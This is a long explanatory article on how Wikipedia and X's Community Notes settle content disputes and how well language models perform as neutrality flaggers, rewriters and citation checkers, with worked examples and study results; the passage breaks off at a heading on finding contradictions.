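# Should language models act as arbiters in collaborative knowledge disputes?

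## How wikis and note systems settle disputes today

A wiki is a website that its readers can edit, and Wikipedia is the best known. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, volunteers use a feature called Community Notes to attach short corrections or context to other people's posts. In both places, many strangers who disagree have to settle on one text, with no editor-in-chief to decide who is right. Each has its own procedures for doing this, and volunteers do most of the work. Language models have begun to take over parts of it. Automated accounts now propose notes that people then rate, and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from the company xAI, a model accepts or rejects edits. Whether a model should do such work depends a good deal on which part it would do.

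### One dispute, five jobs

In an invented example, a Wikipedia article on a city says "The congestion charge failed to reduce traffic." Ana wrote the sentence and cites a newspaper column. Ben wants to change it to "The congestion charge reduced traffic" and cites a report in which the city council counted 6% fewer cars in the first year. They undo each other's edits for two days.

Several people could now help in different ways. A passing reader might flag "failed" as a judgement by putting a warning tag on it. Somebody else might check the sources and find that the council's report covers only twelve junctions, so it supports a narrower claim than Ben's. Another person could draft a replacement, say "The council counted 6% fewer cars at twelve junctions in the first year; critics attribute the fall to roadworks." Somebody could also mediate by talking to Ana and Ben, finding out that Ana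 mostly objects to the council grading its own policy, and helping them towards wording that both can accept. If they never agree, somebody has to decide which sentence stays in the article.

These jobs carry very different amounts of power. Anyone can remove a mistaken tag, but after a mistaken decision every reader sees a lopsided sentence and the losing side is told to stop arguing. An arbiter makes that decision, and it stands whether or not Ana and Ben accept it. A mediator helps them reach their own agreement and cannot impose one. An adviser offers an opinion on the wording or the source, which both of them are free to ignore. In practice one role can turn into another, since an adviser whom everybody always obeys is effectively an arbiter.

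### Wikipedia's policies and its steps for content disputes

Wikipedia's editors judge content against three core policies. Neutral point of view (NPOV) requires articles to represent significant published views fairly and in proportion, without taking sides. The word "failed" breaks that rule if reliable sources disagree about whether it is accurate. Verifiability requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. Ana's column is probably a decent source for the columnist's opinion but a poor one for changes in traffic. The policy of no original research bars editors from adding facts or conclusions that no published source has stated. Ben could not add a trend he had computed himself from the council's raw counts, even if his arithmetic were correct.

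Under all three policies, editors work from what reliable sources have published about the traffic and don't have to find out for themselves what happened to it. This makes many disputes easier to settle, but Ana and Ben can still argue about which sources are reliable and how much space each view deserves.

*I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of disagreement in online conversations, describes the standard way editors flag a disputed article. An editor inserts a "dispute" template, which adds a tag to show readers that someone contests the article's accuracy or neutrality. Variants of the tag can mark a single section or phrase.

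Wikipedia's dispute resolution page directs the parties to discuss the content on the article's talk page. Almost every later step requires evidence that they have really talked there, and arguing through the one-line summaries attached to edits does not count. If two editors remain stuck, they can ask someone outside the dispute for an advisory third opinion. If they disagree about how a policy applies, they can post at a noticeboard for neutrality, source reliability or original research, where editors who know that policy will comment. At the dispute resolution noticeboard, experienced volunteers mediate a discussion between the parties and look for a compromise. Participation is voluntary, but the others may reach a consensus without an editor who stays away.

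A request for comment (RfC) opens the question to every editor on the site and is the closest a content dispute comes to getting a ruling. At the end, an uninvolved editor, called the closer, may read the whole discussion and state its outcome. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* describes this as a neutral editor making a final decision. Wikipedia's essay *Advice on closing discussions*, which gives experienced editors' advice and has no official force, says instead that the closer describes what the participants have decided and does not make the decision. Editors call a closer's personal verdict a "supervote".

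According to the essay, closers should weigh each argument by its grounding in Wikipedia's policies rather than just count votes. They should disregard arguments that misread those policies and give little weight to comments that only endorse an earlier speaker. Suppose twenty editors comment on the congestion charge, and fourteen of them want the narrower wording about twelve junctions. That is 70%, the upper edge of the range (very roughly 30% to 70%) where, by the essay's estimate, most findings of "no consensus" fall, so the strength of the arguments matters a great deal. If the fourteen cite NPOV and bring new sources while the other six mostly write "per Ana", a closer can reasonably find a consensus for the narrower wording.

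The closer is, in effect, partly an arbiter, because Ana has to live with the result even if she still disagrees. But the closer is supposed to use discretion only in reading the discussion, and other editors can challenge a bad reading and overturn it. For extremely contentious questions, the essay recommends a panel, typically of three administrators. Reading the discussion is less separate from deciding the dispute than the essay suggests, though, because saying which arguments rest on policy already goes some way towards saying who is right. The essay's main safeguard is to choose a closer who ideally does not care about the outcome, and it warns off anyone who finds themselves wanting to close a particular RfC.

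People like that are in short supply. Jane Im and three co-authors studied RfCs on the English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. Im (2018) released the dataset of 7,316 requests in *rfc.sql*. According to MIT News, closers formally closed about 57% of them. About 33% went stale, meaning they expired without a resolution, which leaves roughly a tenth that ended informally because the participants plainly agreed. Some requests went stale because they opened with a vague or slanted question, some because they grew into bickering too long for anyone to want to read, and some because their topics were too obscure to attract outsiders. The counts stop in 2017 and the rate may well have changed since, but reading a long quarrel carefully is hard and thankless work, and that difficulty has not obviously gone away. In an early case of a machine acting as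 an adviser, the same team trained a model that predicted with 75% accuracy, a week into a discussion, whether it would go stale.

### Attempts to arbitrate and mediate content

Until late 2003, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales acted as arbiter for all major disputes on the site, according to Steven Zhang's *Dispute resolution* (2012). Wales then handed the job to two new bodies, an Arbitration Committee and a Mediation Committee.

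The Arbitration Committee still issues binding decisions, up to a total ban from editing, but it rules mainly on conduct. It could punish Ana for abusing Ben, but it would not choose between their sentences. The dispute resolution page offers arbitration as a last resort only for disputes that are not about an article's content.

In 2005 some of Wikipedia's arbitrators tried to create a body that could rule on content disputes. The Signpost's *Content arbitration, reform of mediation process discussed*, a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, describes how an arbitrator with the username Raul654 proposed a "Content Committee". The committee would issue a binding ruling when two camps could not compromise between two versions of an article, and the Arbitration Committee would hear appeals. The argument for it was that some conduct cases were really content disputes, so arbitrators kept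 running into questions they had avoided answering.

The objections apply to any arbiter of content. One editor, Meelar, thought that talk pages could already handle most questions of factual accuracy and that other kinds of dispute were the hard ones. A committee that only checked sources, which several people suggested as a milder version, would therefore miss the hard cases. Tony Sidaway doubted that a ruling could help where no wording is neutral enough to satisfy every major party, and argued that such an article will not be stable. The Epopt, an arbitrator, would not agree to hear content disputes. Wikipedia's current list of venues includes no body that arbitrates content.

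Mediation fared badly too. At the time of the 2005 debate, the Mediation Committee had not visibly acted on requests for more than a month and had just lost its chair, and Raul654 called the whole process a failure by design. Editors later disbanded the committee. The Mediation Cabal, an informal rival, was more popular and more effective than the committee for a while, but it closed in 2012.

There is some evidence that mediation can work on a wiki. In August 2012 Zhang, then researching dispute resolution on a fellowship from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, helped reorganize the dispute resolution noticeboard. He added a structured request form, a word limit, and a bot to track cases. The share of disputes resolved rose from about 48% in May to over 64%, and the time to a first response fell by two thirds. The number of volunteers also fell by a fifth, so those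 who remained were working harder. One month on one noticeboard is weak evidence, and Zhang was judging his own reforms. Still, the figures fit editors' complaints to him that the process was confusing and slow and had too few volunteers.

### Community Notes: proposing, rating, scoring

Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes how people take part. A contributor needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. Newcomers start by rating other people's notes and may write their own once their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes often enough.

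Suppose someone posts on X that the congestion charge "cut traffic in half". A contributor who thinks this is misleading flags the post, checks the claim and drafts a short note in one step, usually with a link. Other contributors rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. Nobody mediates disputes over ordinary notes. A contributor who objects can rate the note down or write a competing one, and some competing notes open with "NNN", for "note not needed".

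Ratings give a note one of three statuses. X shows Helpful notes publicly under the post, while Not Helpful notes are those that raters have rejected. Every note starts as Needs More Ratings, and most keep that status. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note needs at least five ratings before scoring can begin, and that its status locks after two weeks.

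A bridging algorithm uses ratings to assign each note a status, favouring notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Twitter staff published the method in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which models every rating as a sum.

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

Ratings count as 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. The overall mean measures how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept measures how generous a particular rater is. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on a single axis of viewpoint. Their product is positive when they are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. Only the note intercept is used as the note's score, because it is the part of the note's popularity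 that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains.

The algorithm infers the political axis from the pattern of ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the sign is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every user and note score on the axis leaves their products unchanged, so a positive score does not indicate a particular political camp.

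The algorithm fits the model by looking for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty, called regularization, for large values. Wojcik and colleagues set this penalty five times as high for intercepts as for factors (0.15 against 0.03), so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's broad appeal. They did this because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

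In 2022, a note was labeled Helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or below. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same upper threshold but puts the lower one at −0.05. A note between the two thresholds stays at Needs More Ratings. X has kept adding to the scorer, including confidence adjustments and separate models for some topics, so the two thresholds do not decide every case.

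### A worked example

A small example shows which notes the formula scores highly. To keep the arithmetic easy, it leaves out regularization and sets the overall mean and all the rater intercepts to zero. Ten people rate two notes on the post about the congestion charge. Eight dislike the charge and have factor +1, and two favour it and have factor −1.

Note A gives the council's figure of 6%, with a link. Six of the eight opponents and both supporters like it. Note B gives the same figure and adds that the council lies about everything. All eight opponents like it, but neither supporter does.

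| | Opponents who like it (factor +1) | Supporters who like it (factor −1) | Approval | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| Note B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model predicts an opponent's rating as the note's intercept plus its factor, and a supporter's rating as the intercept minus the factor. The best fit matches each group's average rating, so the intercept is halfway between the two averages. For note A, the averages are 0.75 and 1, so the intercept is 0.875. For note B, they are 1 and 0, so it is 0.5.

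A plain vote cannot distinguish the two notes, but the bridging score can, because it averages the two camps rather than the ten people. The two supporters therefore count as much as the eight opponents. Birdwatch's original rule required 84% of ratings to be helpful, so both notes would have narrowly failed. The example's numbers do not translate into statuses on X. The real scorer also fits the mean and the rater intercepts, which account for part of the approval, and it shrinks every intercept, so note B's 0.5 does not show that it would meet the 0.40 threshold.

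### Agreement is not truth

This calculation does not check the notes against the council's report. If all ten raters liked a false note, its intercept would be 1, higher than either note in the table. X promises only that a note appears when enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. Goyal and colleagues say there is no ground truth for note quality, so anyone evaluating the system has to rely on internal consistency and performance.

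Agreement across camps may still be a decent stand-in for accuracy, and some evidence supports this. Mohammadi and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that contributors' verdicts often match those of professional fact-checkers. Wojcik and colleagues showed survey respondents misleading tweets with and without notes. Notes picked by the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, and notes picked by the bridging method made them 41% less likely. The 41% figure probably overstates the method's effect, since the team used the same survey wave to choose among algorithms. In a later wave, with new notes and a lower threshold for including them, the reduction was about 26%.

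The more obvious weakness is that most notes are never published. Mohammadi and colleagues found that over the first four years, 87.7% of notes stayed at Needs More Ratings and only 8.3% became Helpful, after an average delay of 26 hours. A post by Donald Trump with his mugshot drew 90 notes, the most of any post, and none of them reached Helpful. Some of the unpublished notes were surely bad or unnecessary, but *The trust consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies disinformation, found that accurate and well-sourced notes on politically charged events frequently went unpublished. One should expect this from the formula, which treats a correct note just like note B when the camps disagree about the facts themselves.

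People can also organize to withhold agreement. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note down, and about a day later its status returned to Needs More Ratings. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the drop, but the reporters found at least twenty other such appeals across that channel and one other.

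The way X judges raters creates a subtler pressure. Since September 2022, a contributor's standing has risen when their ratings match a note's final status and fallen when they do not. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, meaning that people learn to rate as they expect the outcome to go. This is plausible, and raters who had been active before the change shifted more than newcomers did, which supports it. But Twitter changed owners that same autumn, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effects of other changes.

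Both research groups propose changing how much weight each rater gets. Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the model has accounted for their viewpoint, even if they keep dissenting from the majority. Goyal and colleagues would favour raters whose judgements track a note's estimated quality after the model has adjusted for viewpoint. On heavily rated notes, their version matched the existing algorithm's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. Faster and more robust scoring would be useful, but both methods learn whom to trust from the ratings alone, so somebody still has to read the council's report to check the claim.

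## Flagging wording that is not neutral

A neutrality flagger is software that flags wording that is not neutral, as a reader might by putting a warning tag on "failed". It takes in text and returns a label such as "neutral" or "biased", sometimes with a probability, a reason or the rule that the text breaks.

The text can be a passage from an article, a single edit, or the wording before and after an edit. A before-and-after pair carries more information. If Ben changes "failed to reduce traffic" to "reduced traffic", the new sentence looks ordinary by itself, and his reversal of a disputed claim is visible only when the two versions are compared.

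Some slant comes from loaded words such as "failed" or "unfortunately", which a flagger can find without knowing anything about the subject. But suppose an article on a traffic charge says "The council counted 6% fewer cars at twelve junctions in the first year" and omits five independent studies that found no change. That sentence contains no loaded words, so a flagger could detect the slant only by knowing what the reliable sources say about the charge and how many of them say it. A flagger needs the same kind of knowledge to detect undue weight, such as three paragraphs given to a view that hardly anyone holds.

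*Assessing the Neutrality of Edits on Wikipedia* (Porios, Guerin and Schneier, 2024) addresses part of this harder problem. Using the war in Gaza as a case study, it presents a classifier that sorts edits by whether they make an article more neutral, less neutral or neither. This is closer to what editors want to know, but the answer depends on what the article already contains. For example, adding one side's casualty figures might fix an omission or worsen an imbalance. The paper describes the classifier as work in progress, so it is better evidence of what people want from a flagging tool than of what such a tool can do.

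### How closely models matched Wikipedia's editors

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models on wording alone. Their sentences came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which other researchers had built from 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019. Each pair in the corpus contains a sentence before and after a Wikipedia editor changed it and gave neutrality as the reason. The original counts as biased and the revision as neutral.

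The team drew a sample of 300 sentences, half neutral and half not, so guessing would score 50%. They gave the sentences to GPT-4 (a preview version from January 2024), GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium. The prompts contained either no definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's rules, or a version of those rules that dealt only with wording. The team tried each prompt with and without ten labelled examples from the same topic.

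Across all these conditions, the models were right 58% of the time. GPT-4 did best, scoring 63% when it had Wikipedia's rules and no examples. When the team then had it reason step by step, with twenty examples and an explanation for each, it scored 64%, the highest in the study but not significantly different from 63%. Supplying the rules made no significant difference to any of the models.

The models also made opposite mistakes. GPT-3.5 flagged too many sentences as biased, 83% without examples and 59% with them. Mistral-Medium flagged too few, while GPT-4's errors were about evenly balanced. Two wikis with the same policy could therefore apply quite different standards of neutrality if they used different models.

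When the models correctly identified a biased sentence, it often contained an obviously subjective word such as "brilliant". Relying on such words fails when a sentence reports somebody else's opinion or uses a charged term accurately. GPT-4 flagged a sentence for stating an opinion as fact when it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-3.5 objected to "Zionist" in a description of Lehi, a Zionist paramilitary group. These are serious mistakes for a tool that checks contested articles, which consist largely of attributed opinions and politically charged names.

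It is hard to say how much of the 36% error rate is due to the models themselves, because each label reflects one editor's judgement at one moment and the models did not see the rest of the article. One of the supposedly biased sentences they usually missed was about being able to see far across Lake Michigan on a clear day, and it is not obvious what is biased about it.

Ashkinaze and colleagues did check for one kind of noise. Earlier work suggested that 5.6% of the changes in the corpus had nothing to do with bias, so they randomly relabelled that share of the biased sentences as neutral, and average accuracy barely changed. But the check does not measure how often a second editor would have disagreed with the first. Having a panel of Wikipedia editors label the same sentences would give a fairer target, and the team agree that this would be the ideal baseline.

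All three models are also old. The team first released their results in 2024, and Bayer and Bri (2026), reviewing the study for the Signpost in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, call GPT-3.5 "rather dated". The largest of the three did best, and models from 2025 and 2026 may well do much better, so 64% is a poor estimate of a current model's score. But even a better model would lack the context of the rest of the article if it received only a sentence.

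### Rewriting more than the editors did

Once an editor has flagged a sentence, a model can suggest a replacement. Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 of the biased sentences in four ways. It rewrote each sentence directly or after first criticizing it, both with and without an instruction to change as few words as possible.

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the Wikipedia editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Not counting common words like "the", it added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about 4 for the editors. The editors mostly fixed sentences by cutting, while GPT-4 added more than it cut. With direct rewriting, the instruction to make minimal changes raised the share of GPT-4's removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made from 77% to 67%.

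Some of the extra changes were harmless tidying, but others defeated the purpose of the edit. For example, GPT-4 deleted "noted" from a description of a photographer but added that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". Two members of the team read 48 rewrites closely and found no invented facts. The most common unnecessary additions were hedges and token mentions of another viewpoint.

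The team then recruited 147 people in the United States through Prolific, a paid research site. For each biased sentence, participants saw a Wikipedia editor's rewrite and one of GPT-4's without knowing which was which. They picked GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. In a pilot that also let people call the two equally neutral, they did so in 21% of cases, and the preference for GPT-4 remained.

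This is a clear preference, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 followed the policy better. The participants did not have the article or its sources, so they could judge whether a sentence sounded neutral but not whether it represented the sources fairly. GPT-4 had also corrected grammar and smoothed the style, which may have made its sentences sound more impartial.

The participants may have been right in some cases. One sentence said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is if anything worse, while one of GPT-4's versions said "claims to treat". Ashkinaze and colleagues think GPT-4 arguably applied the policy more faithfully here. Its version did remove the endorsement, but its instructions were also to avoid phrasing that implies how believable a statement is, as "claims" does.

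They say the same about a sentence on a wrestler in which GPT-4 replaced "gimmick" with "persona". "Gimmick" is the ordinary word for a performer's character in professional wrestling, so an editor who knows the subject had good reason to keep it, though most readers would probably approve of the change.

Small edits also help prevent further disputes between editors, a benefit that someone reading a single sentence cannot see. If Ana and Ben disagree over the word "failed" and a model returns the sentence with fourteen changes, they have thirteen more changes to argue about, and somebody has to check each one against the sources. Bayer and Bri suggest that editors may make only conservative changes to each other's writing to keep the peace. They also report that the English Wikipedia recently banned adding unreviewed model output, partly because of the clean-up work. Readers' preferences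 are a good reason to let a model offer alternative wordings, but the people who maintain the article should choose among them.

### When slanted edits are rare

Half the sentences in the study were biased, but the share of biased edits on a wiki is probably much lower. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 edits are biased and that a model classifies 64% of both biased and neutral edits correctly. It would flag 32 of the 50 biased edits and 36% of the 950 neutral ones, or 342. Only about 9% of its 374 flags would be correct, and an editor who checked them all would read almost eleven neutral edits for every biased one.

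Engineers working on Wikipedia ran into the same problem. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Retrain peacock detection model for production use* (2025) lists four candidate models that were right between 53% and 62% of the time on whole articles. An engineer warned there that half of the test items were positive and that the scores might not carry over to real use, where the engineer expected far fewer positives.

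"Peacock" is Wikipedia's term for promotional wording. In 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation tested whether large language models could detect it, aiming for more than 70% of flags to be correct and more than 50% of cases to be caught. The Foundation's *Detecting Peacock behavior with LLMs* reports that the best result from two prompted models, Aya 23 and Gemma, was 54% of flags correct and 24% of cases caught. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached 72% and 40% after training on labelled examples, which met the first target but not the second.

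The 72% also comes from a test in which half the items were positive. It implies that the model wrongly flagged about 16% of the negative ones. The table shows what would happen if the same error rates held for the 1,000 edits.

| Flagger | Slanted edits flagged (of 50) | Sound edits flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 64% of the time on both kinds | 32 | 342 | 9% |
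| Wikimedia's BERT model from 2024 | 20 | about 148 | 12% |
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | about 48 | about 48 | 50% |

If 5% of the wording it checks is slanted, even a flagger that is right 95% of the time would be wrong in half of its flags. The 5% is only an assumption, and the share of false flags falls quickly if slant is more common. A wiki can also set a higher threshold so that the software flags only the clearest cases, though it will then miss more slanted wording. A false flag does little harm if a writer can dismiss it with one click, but it would do real damage if it automatically undid the edit.

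### Tone Check on Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation made Tone Check, formerly Peacock Check, dismissible. It uses a BERT model to look for promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language in text that newcomers are about to publish. A list of suspect words would have been too crude. The Foundation's *Tone Check* reports that 56% of newer contributors' edits that added content contained a listed peacock word, but that editors reverted only 22% of those. The figures imply a revert rate of about 15% for edits without such a word, so a listed word is only a weak sign that an edit will be reverted.

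In the Wikimedia Foundation's design for Tone Check, the model receives the language, the original text and the modified text. The software highlights a suspect sentence and shows a card beside it that explains the concern. The writer can revise the sentence or decline. If the writer publishes wording that the model has detected, the edit gets a tag. Tone Check therefore advises writers but does not stop them from publishing.

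The Tone Check model started with English, French, Japanese, Spanish and Portuguese, and supported 17 languages by the time of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Language expansion for Tone Check model*. The Foundation wants about 1,000 labelled samples before adding another language, partly because each Wikipedia has its own rules about biased language. A model that processes Polish well may still fail to identify wording that Polish Wikipedia's editors object to.

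In September 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began a randomized test of Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Its *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025) covers the first two weeks, when the card appeared in 125 of 1,377 published edits that added content, or 9%. The card did not seem to deter writers, who completed 66.7% of the edits in which it appeared, against 68.3% of comparable edits in the control group. Editors reverted edits with the card less often than comparable edits without it, by 5% on desktop and 19% on mobile.

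These results are encouraging but very early, and the sample is small. When writers revised the flagged text, editors reverted their edits only slightly more than half as often as comparable control edits. Some of that difference may arise because people who take advice are probably more careful to begin with. A lower revert rate is also an imperfect sign of neutrality, because a publicist who follows the card's advice may produce smoother advertising that patrolling editors are less likely to notice.

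Writers dismissed at least one flag in 57% of the published edits where the card appeared. This could mean that the model was often wrong or that the writers were. The test plan, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* (2025), measures false positives by counting people who decline to revise and say the flag was irrelevant. This count is a good measure of annoyance but a poor measure of error, because it relies on writers to judge the neutrality of their own sentences.

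Experienced volunteers are better judges, and the Wikimedia Foundation asked for at least three per language (*Invite volunteers to review Peacock language model (v1)*). Finding suitable edits for them to review was difficult. In a later round, some Hebrew samples contained only added references, which have no tone to assess, according to the Foundation's *Enable volunteer evaluation of Tone Check model in additional languages* (2025).

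After the test, the Wikimedia Foundation planned to turn Tone Check on by default for newer contributors to the three Wikipedias in March 2026, and has since marked the release complete. A related feature, Revise Tone, uses the model to find suspect passages in existing articles and invites newcomers to improve them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* (2026) reports that newcomers' completion rate was 38.7% higher than for the usual copy-editing task, with no drop in edit quality. This shows that newcomers will do the work, but not whether it made the articles more neutral. Since July 2026, the feature has been open to everyone on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias.

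Volunteers have tested the tool and helped shape it. After discussing possible misuses with them, the Wikimedia Foundation changed the card to make the tool's uncertainty clearer. A community call in April 2025 prompted the Foundation to plan settings that each wiki could control, including a list of words never to flag and the minimum confidence for showing a card. A proposed silent mode would tag edits without interrupting the writer. Another proposed setting would switch the check off for whole types of page, such as biographies, political ideologies and active conflicts. That would be a sensible precaution, because disputes on those pages are often about which facts to include and how much space to give them, and a tool that looks for loaded words cannot help much with either.

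## Judging sources and whether they support a claim

Arguments about which facts belong in an article usually become arguments about sources. People can then confuse four different questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether it is reliable for this particular claim, and how much weight it deserves relative to everything else published on the subject.

Ana and Ben can answer the first two questions by opening the council's report. The report exists, but it covers only twelve junctions, too few to support Ben's broad sentence. Both can check this for themselves, so they should be able to agree on it whatever they think of the charge.

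Whether the council is a reliable judge of its own policy depends on Wikipedia's rules about independent sources and on the specific claim. The council is a good source for how many cars it counted but a weaker one for why the number fell. How much weight a claim deserves depends on what other people have published. Nobody could judge either reliability or weight from the report alone.

### Fake sources, and real ones that don't fit

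Software is good at checking whether a source exists. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a test in which a program looked up 331,809 citations produced by language models and found just over half of them invalid.

The team then checked samples of 400 accepted and 400 rejected citations by hand. All of the accepted citations were real, and 392 of the rejected ones were invalid. Details such as authors' names need checking too. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a citation that existing tools passed because it looked plausible, although it named the wrong authors. A checker that compared each field with the official record caught the mistake.

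A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a machine-assisted draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France that cited a specific page of a book. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found that it did not discuss the family.

Citing real sources that don't support the claim seems to be a common problem in articles written with AI. Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new editors, reported on such articles in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, a page on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, quotes the main result: more than two-thirds of 178 articles contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant-sounding sources that did not contain the information.

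Chatbots also cite sources that do not fully support their answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

### How a citation checker works

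A citation checker extracts the claim, fetches the source, finds the relevant passage, decides whether it supports the claim and shows the passage to an editor. *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a Wikimedia Foundation researcher's 2026 work log on Phabricator, shows that much can go wrong before a model makes any judgement. The researcher started with 300 edits from December 2025 that seemed to add references to the English Wikipedia.

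Extracting the claim a citation supports is difficult because a citation at the end of a paragraph may cover one sentence or the whole paragraph. Some checkers take the whole cited sentence, while others take all the text since the previous citation. A language model can also split the text into separate factual claims.

Fetching the source caused more trouble. Eight of the 300 edits were no longer available, and another 41 did not yield both a claim and a web address, often because the source was a book. Of the remaining 251 sources, 192 loaded, but some were only paywalls or abstracts. The researcher concluded that a checker could not judge almost half of new citations. The checker should report these as unchecked, since a blocked page is not evidence against the claim. A wiki that favoured citations a machine can check would push editors towards free web pages and away from books and journals,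 which are often better sources.

Once the checker has the text, it has to find the evidence, which is sometimes spread over several passages. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* that search methods did much worse when the evidence was spread over two or three sentences. In the cited sources, these sentences were on average 8.7 sentences apart. This should be easier for models that can read a whole document.

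Whether a source supports a sentence is rarely a plain yes or no, because one sentence can contain several claims. The researcher counted four in a sentence from the Foundation's sample, which said that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. The first fifty sentences averaged 4.5 claims. A source might confirm the signing and the year but never call A&M a major label. Many editors would accept that source, but a strict checker would report only partial support. When the researcher tested a mid-sized open model, gpt-oss-20B, on 37 examples, it was good at recognizing unsupported claims but too strict with some supported ones. In one case it required evidence that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American.

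Showing the passage lets editors make this last judgement themselves. *Source Verification AI Assistant* (Phlsph7, 2023) describes an early volunteer tool that tries to quote the sentences that support a claim. For Ben's edit, a useful checker would quote the line about twelve junctions. Editors can use an ordinary text search to confirm that the quotation appears in the source, so they don't have to trust the model about that.

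### From SIDE to current checkers

The best-known early system was SIDE, which a team mostly from Meta built to find weak Wikipedia citations and suggest better ones. It searched a snapshot of 134 million web pages (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*). A BERT model scored how well each passage supported the claim, and each page received the score of its best passage. If another page scored higher than the one Wikipedia cited, SIDE suggested it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

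To test the scoring, the team mixed citations from Wikipedia's best articles with citations that editors had tagged as failing verification. At a threshold that caught only 15% of the failures, about 90% of SIDE's flags were correct. But the test was easier than it looks because bad citations often linked to a site's front page, so measuring how specific the web address was also worked surprisingly well.

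Paid annotators preferred SIDE's suggestion 70% of the time for the 10% of citations it scored lowest. But the annotators agreed with each other only weakly and saw just one passage from each source. The team rechecked 136 citations in which annotators had found no evidence, and about 30% fully supported the claim.

Wikipedia users were less enthusiastic. Scientific American reports that 21% preferred SIDE's citation and 10% the existing one. *Wikipedia at 24* (University of Edinburgh, 2025) reports that Aleksandra Urman, a computational scientist at the University of Zurich, pointed out that users were twice as likely to want neither source as to want SIDE's. In those cases, an editor would still have to find a source.

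Newer checkers use general-purpose language models. Alaexis, a volunteer, reports in *AI Source Verification* that one such tool catches about 70% of citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. Alaexis also warns that most of the tool's warnings are false positives, since only one in 20 to 50 checks reveals a real problem. If 30 of 1,000 citations were bad, the tool would catch 21 of them and wrongly flag up to 145 good ones, so perhaps one warning in eight would be right.

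The tool's warnings are much more likely to be right for newcomers' citations. The Foundation's researcher read 51 citations from people with fewer than ten edits and judged that about 30% fully supported the claim, 25% partly supported it and 25% did not support it. Most of the rest were in other languages or inaccessible. If a quarter of citations are bad and the tool's error rates stay the same, about 60% of its warnings would be right. That is accurate enough to help experienced editors decide which new edits to read first. Alaexis is wary of using the tool as an automatic filter, because false alarms could discourage newcomers.

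The share of citations that count as bad also depends heavily on the standard. Walden and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check claims in 1,485 biographies and found that about 27% of the cited claims they checked in the main text had no support in sources freely available online. In the 2026 version, they put the figure at about 30%. Their method splits sentences into small claims and can miss support cited in a neighbouring sentence, so it finds many more problems than Alaexis does.

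The model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But human agreement was only moderate (54 on a scale where 100 is perfect), and the team tested the model on the same 160 claims they had used to choose its instructions, which probably made the model look better.

### Finding contradictions

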